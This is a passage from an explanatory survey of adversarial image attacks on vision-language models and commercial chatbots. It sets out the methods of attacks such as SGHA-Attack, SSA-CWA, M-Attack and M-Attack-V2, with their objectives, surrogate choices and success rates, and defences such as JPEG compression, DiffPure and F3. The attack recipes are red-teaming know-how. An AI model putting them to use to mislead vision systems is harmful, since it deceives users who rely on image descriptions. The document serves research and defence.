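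Zhang, Bai and colleagues also tested visual question answering, with questions about writing in photographs. Kimi-VL answered 8.0% of the questions wrongly on the original images and between 51.0% and 56.2% under the eight attacks. The same attacks differed far more in captioning, where their success rates on Kimi-VL ranged from 17.4% to 33.2%. The similar error rates in question answering suggest that perturbations of this strength may simply make small writing hard to read, regardless of their direction. A comparison with random noise would be needed to separate this effect from genuine transfer.

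### SGHA-Attack matches the intermediate layers too

AttackVLM and Chain of Attack compare only the encoder's final embeddings. An image encoder builds these up over many layers, and two encoders may compute similar final embeddings in different ways. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives targeted attacks more guidance at each stage of the surrogate.

SGHA-Attack generates a pool of pictures from the target text and keeps the five that CLIP rates as most similar to it. The altered image is to resemble a weighted average of all five, so that it does not depend on the details of any one picture. The weights are nearly equal at the chosen setting. The full attack minimises

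L = L_text + λ₁ · L_pictures + λ₂ · L_layers + λ₃ · L_layer-text

L_text is the distance between the final image embedding and the target text, and L_pictures is the distance between that embedding and the five pictures. L_layers compares the image with the pictures at layers inside the encoder (7, 9 and 11 for CLIP ViT-B/32), using both the encoder's summary of the whole image and the average of its patch embeddings. L_layer-text compares intermediate image features with text features from the corresponding depth of the text encoder. All distances are one minus the cosine similarity.

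Wang, Luo and colleagues tested 1,000 image-text pairs with a perturbation budget of 8 levels and 100 attack steps. As in Chain of Attack, GPT-4 judged whether the answers matched the target text. The table gives the targeted success rates.

| Victim | Image encoder | Text matching | Picture matching | Chain of Attack | SGHA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 48.2% | 72.1% | 73.2% | 89.4% |
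| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 70.6% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 94.7% |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 73.7% | 84.0% | 81.3% | 95.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 72.0% | 81.0% | 78.7% | 95.6% |
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.6% | 61.0% | 42.4% | 96.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | CLIP ViT-L/14, higher resolution | 4.1% | 15.6% | 10.6% | 73.4% |

The most consistent finding about AttackVLM is that picture matching outperforms text matching on all six victim models. Chain of Attack does worse than plain picture matching on five of the six. Model size is again a poor predictor of resistance. UniDiffuser, the smallest model with 1.4 billion parameters, resists SGHA-Attack better than four models about ten times its size. LLaVA-NeXT, with 72 billion, is the hardest target, but it also uses a different version of the encoder.

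Most of SGHA-Attack's gain on LLaVA comes from comparing image features in the encoder's intermediate layers. Text matching alone had a targeted success rate of 27.6%. Adding the five pictures raised it to 66.1%, while adding only the intermediate-layer comparison raised it to 92.9%. All the terms together reached 96.4%.

These figures look incompatible with the earlier ones for LLaVA. Picture matching had targeted success rates of 2.6% and 3.6% in Xie and colleagues' tests but 61.0% here. Zhao and colleagues found that CLIP scores rose by only 0.012 on a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, whereas Wang, Luo and colleagues measured a rise of 0.226 on a LLaVA of the same size, with the same budget and number of steps.

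The choice of surrogate probably explains most of this. Xie and colleagues attacked every victim with CLIP ViT-B/16, which none of the LLaVA models use. Wang, Luo and colleagues do not state which surrogate they used for each open victim, but they give separate layer settings for ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-G encoders, the three sizes their victims use. If they matched the surrogate to the victim, the attacker had white-box access to the victim's encoder or a closely related one, and only the projector and language model were unknown. The sharp drop on LLaVA-NeXT, whose encoder is a variant of LLaVA's, is consistent with this. The high success rates would then apply to chatbots built on a known public encoder.

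Ordinary image processing also weakens the attack. After JPEG compression at quality 75, SGHA-Attack's targeted success fell from 96.4% to 38.1% on LLaVA and from 94.7% to 27.4% on BLIP-2, but it fell less on UniDiffuser, from 89.4% to 77.1%. The success rate of picture matching fell to 11.4% on LLaVA and 12.4% on BLIP-2. Zhao and colleagues avoided this loss by saving their images as PNG files, which lose no detail, but an attacker who uploads a picture to a website or a commercial chatbot cannot control how it is processed before it reaches the encoder.

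## Attacks on commercial chatbots, from Bard to GPT-6

Companies do not publish the image encoders of their commercial chatbots, so an attacker cannot choose a surrogate known to match the victim. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, tested transfer under these conditions on Bard, which had recently begun to accept images.

### The attack on Bard

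Dong and colleagues compared two attacks. The image embedding attack needs only encoders. With v as the original image, v′ as the altered one and Iᵢ as the surrogate encoders, it maximises

Σᵢ ‖Iᵢ(v′) − Iᵢ(v)‖²

The image embedding attack pushes the image away from its original embedding on all the surrogate models at once. The text description attack uses complete open models that write text, and maximises the probability that they answer with a sentence chosen by the attacker. It targets a particular sentence because a model made less likely to give one correct description could still give another.

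To limit overfitting, each attack used three surrogates and an optimisation method called SSA-CWA. The method randomly varies the image's frequency content before computing gradients, and it favours perturbations that still work on all the surrogates when pixel values shift slightly.

Dong and colleagues changed the pixel values of 100 photographs by up to 16 levels each and, in September 2023, asked Bard to describe the results. They counted an attack as successful only if Bard misidentified the main object, so wrong colours, counts or backgrounds were not enough. The embedding attack succeeded on 22% of the images and the text attack on 10%. They suggest that the embedding attack did better because the surrogates' image encoders resembled Bard's, while their language models were much smaller and less like Bard's.

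The images from the embedding attack also misled GPT-4V in 45% of cases, Bing Chat in 26% and Baidu's ERNIE Bot in 86%. Bing Chat refused to describe another 30% because it detected noise in them, so it was wrong about more than a third of the rest. Some altered images also got past Bard's safety filters.

### Adding more surrogates

In a small test on 20 images, the embedding attack fooled Bard on at most one image with a single surrogate and on four with all three. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, studied this effect on a larger scale, using up to 64 image classifiers as surrogates for targeted attacks on other classifiers. The success rate followed the formula

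success rate = α · log T + C

where T is the number of surrogates, and α and C depend on the victim and the target. Each doubling of T therefore adds the same number of percentage points, until the rate nears 100%.

Averaging the gradients of many surrogates worked poorly because the gradients increasingly cancelled each other out, and with 30 surrogates the optimisation stalled. SSA-CWA avoided this by searching for changes on which the surrogates agree.

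Liu, Chen and colleagues then used 12 CLIP encoders as surrogates to try to make commercial chatbots mention a cat, car, ship, deer or bird that was not in the picture. The choice of object can affect success as much as the choice of chatbot. With a perturbation budget of 16 levels, success ranged from 52% for cars to 99% for cats on GPT-4o, and from 42% to 91% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### M-Attack matches crops instead of whole images

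In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set the harder goal of making the chatbot describe the altered image much as it would describe a particular target photograph. By this standard, SSA-CWA succeeded in only 9% of cases on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The failed perturbations were spread almost evenly over the image and had little recognisable structure. Chatbots often detected a disturbance, calling such images "blurry" or "abstract", but did not recognise the target.

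The researchers' method, M-Attack, modifies the image matching introduced by AttackVLM. At each step, it takes a random crop covering at least half of the altered image and enlarges it to full size. It then moves the crop's embedding toward that of a random crop from the target image, averaged over three CLIP surrogates. Successive crops overlap but differ, so the perturbation has to resemble the target in many partial views.

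Matching whole images gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the chatbots, the same pattern of overfitting seen in earlier attacks. Cropping the altered image accounted for most of the improvement, while cropping the target had little effect. Rotating or shifting the image also worked fairly well, but changing its colours did not. Using only one surrogate reduced success by about 40%.

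With a budget of 16 levels, M-Attack succeeded in 95% of cases on GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and 94% on o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. The researchers suggest that reasoning in text gave no protection because it starts from the same corrupted image features. The attack succeeded less often on Gemini 2.0 Flash (78%), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (37%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29%).

### M-Attack-V2 averages over many crops

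M-Attack computes each step from a single pair of crops. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this makes successive steps almost unrelated. Even where their crops overlapped, the cosine similarity of the gradients was close to zero.

They give two reasons. First, a vision transformer divides its input into a fixed grid of patches, so moving the crop by a few pixels changes the content of every patch and therefore the gradient. With the target held constant, gradient similarity between two crops fell below 0.1 once their overlap was less than 80% of their combined area. Second, cropping the target makes this worse because it changes the goal from step to step, as one crop may show the main object and the next mostly background.

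M-Attack-V2 therefore averages the gradients of ten crops at each step. Each gradient consists of a direction that all crops share and a deviation that depends on the particular crop. Averaging keeps the shared direction and reduces the deviations. For K crops, the variance of the average satisfies

Var ≤ σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρ̄σ²

where σ² is the variance for a single crop and ρ̄ is the average correlation between the deviations of two crops. In an invented example with σ² = 1 and ρ̄ = 0.1, ten crops bring the bound down to 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19. A hundred crops lower it only to about 0.11, at ten times the cost. In the researchers' tests, the similarity of successive gradients rose from near zero to about 0.2.

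M-Attack-V2 keeps the target picture nearly whole and adds similar photographs as extra targets, which adds some variety without changing the attack's goal. It also carries earlier gradients forward and uses surrogates that divide images into patches of different sizes. In one series of tests on GPT-6 Astra, the full method succeeded in 68% of cases. Removing the crop averaging lowered the rate to 57%, and removing the extra targets as well lowered it to 49%. The full method without the carried-over gradients succeeded in 70% of cases, so that component did not help on this model.

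### Success on the 2026 models

Zhao, Li and colleagues compared the attacks on 100 pairs of source and target photographs with a budget of 16 levels. The ranges for AttackVLM cover three surrogates. The attack in the last row also uses two surrogates other than CLIP, DINOv2 and a small open chatbot-style model.

| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Grok 4.7 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
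|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 0–2% | 1–3% | 1–2% | 1–5% | 1–2% |
| SGHA-Attack | 2% | 3% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| SSA-CWA | 11% | 12% | 17% | 26% | 10% |
| M-Attack | 40% | 40% | 85% | 95% | 88% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 60% | 61% | 97% | 98% | 95% |
| M-Attack-V2, more surrogates | 73% | 75% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

SGHA-Attack almost never works here, although it reached 96% on LLaVA with half this budget. This fits the suspicion that its high success rates depended on a surrogate closely related to the victim's encoder. However, the comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers had to use the target photograph instead of the generated pictures SGHA-Attack normally uses.

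Newer models are not always harder to attack. M-Attack's success rate fell from 98% on GPT-5 to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The older and newer tests used different judges, but this is very unlikely to explain large shifts in opposite directions. A change of image encoder might explain them, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses which encoder it uses.

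*Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Yao, Zhu and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack that uses an image generator to blend target content gradually into a picture, and reports that it works on GPT-5 and Grok-4.

Shrinking the perturbation lowers success rates most on the models that are hardest to attack. When Zhao, Li and colleagues reduced the perturbation budget to 8 levels, M-Attack-V2's success rate fell to 44% on GPT-6 Astra and 51% on GPT-6.1 Sol. At 4 levels it fell to 13% and 20%, and no other attack they tested at that budget exceeded 8% on any GPT-6 model. On Grok 4.7, M-Attack-V2 still succeeded in 98% of cases at 8 levels and 57% at 4.

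### How firm the success rates are

These rates depend on a language model's judgement. The chatbot describes both the altered image and the target photograph, and the judge scores how similar the two descriptions are. A score above 0.3 counts as success, so the descriptions don't have to match in every detail. In the 2026 study, the judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the models attacked.

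A second measure counts how many human-chosen keywords for the target photograph appear in the chatbot's description. M-Attack-V2 got at least half of the keywords into 50% of GPT-6 Astra's descriptions, but all of them into only 20%. On Claude Sonnet 5.5 the figures were 88% and 48%. The attack often conveys the main subject of the target without the whole scene. The most lenient version, which requires a quarter of the keywords, is less informative because some matches must be coincidental. AttackVLM scored 13–14% on it with GPT-6 Astra, although the judge found almost no successful attacks.

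The 60% success rate is also imprecise because it comes from only 100 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with 1,000 pairs, and M-Attack-V2 succeeded in 53% of cases on GPT-6 Astra, against 28% for M-Attack. M-Attack-V2's advantage is well supported, but the 60% estimate is probably a little too high.

Results also vary when the images stay the same. In three of the paper's comparisons on 100 pairs with the standard settings, M-Attack-V2 scored 60%, 68% and 69% on GPT-6 Astra. On GPT-6 Luna, its scores ranged from 58% to 76%. Random variation in the chatbots' answers probably explains part of this. A difference of a few points between two attacks on these models is therefore weak evidence that one attack is better.

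### Defences

Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on altered images, is arguably the most effective defence for image models. Dong and colleagues doubted that it would suit large chatbots, because it makes training much longer, can reduce accuracy on ordinary images and may not protect against other kinds of perturbation. They preferred to clean the image before the model processes it.

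Zhao, Li and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on older chatbots: JPEG compression at quality 75, and DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove it. The table shows how often M-Attack-V2 still succeeded.

| Preprocessing | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG compression | 97% | 68% | 82% |
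| DiffPure, light | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| DiffPure, strong | 7% | 6% | 8% |

JPEG compression greatly weakened SGHA-Attack on LLaVA, but it does little against M-Attack-V2, which had twice the pixel budget in these tests. Strong purification with a diffusion model stops nearly all attacks, but it comes close to redrawing the picture. The tests measured only whether the chatbot still described the target image, so they do not show how often it described the original image correctly again.

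The attacker in these tests did not adapt to the preprocessing. An attacker who expected it could optimise the perturbation to survive it. Even without such knowledge, Liu, Chen and colleagues raised attack success against image classifiers protected by DiffPure by more than 30% just by adding ordinary surrogates.

People can detect some of the altered images, but not reliably. Zhao, Li and colleagues showed participants 25 images altered by M-Attack-V2 and 25 clean ones, and asked which were altered. With a budget of 16 levels, participants identified 42% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. With 8 levels, they identified 27% and wrongly flagged 7%. Participants knew that some images had been altered, so people who aren't looking for changes would probably notice fewer. In a separate comparison at 16 levels, participants judged 32% of M-Attack-V2's images to be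 altered, 30% of M-Attack's and 54% of SSA-CWA's.

In *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) proposed a defence that uses the chatbot's own attention, the weights its language model gives to different parts of the image. An attack distorts these weights. They found that adding random noise to an attacked image moves the weights back toward their normal pattern, although the answers mostly stay wrong. F3 therefore makes a noisy copy of the attacked image, then changes each pixel value in the attacked image by up to 32 levels to bring the model's attention closer to its pattern for the copy. This requires the model's gradients, so only someone with access to the model's parameters can use F3.

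On LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, an attack lowered the score for answering questions about images from 76.2 to 17.2, and the F3 defence raised it to 54.9. On Qwen2.5-VL, the score fell from 80.5 to 22.7 and recovered to 47.6. On InstructBLIP, F3's strongest setting raised the score on attacked images from 24.9 to 54.7 but lowered it on clean images from 76.0 to 63.3. With those scores, applying F3 to every image improves the average only if about 30% or more of the images are attacks. DiffPure raised InstructBLIP's score on attacked images to 61.6, compared with 52.5 for F3, but made answering about 50 times slower, while F3 made it about four times slower.

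Zhang, Xie and colleagues also tested attackers who adapted their attacks to F3. LLaVA-1.5 scored 60.2 and Qwen2.5-VL 50.9, both higher than against the attacker who didn't know about the defence. Adapting may still help, because the informed attacker had a budget of only 8 levels, against 16 for the other, and the researchers had cut the informed attack from its default of 100 steps to 20 to save computation. All of these were white-box attacks on open models, so F3's effect on images transferred to a commercial chatbot may differ.
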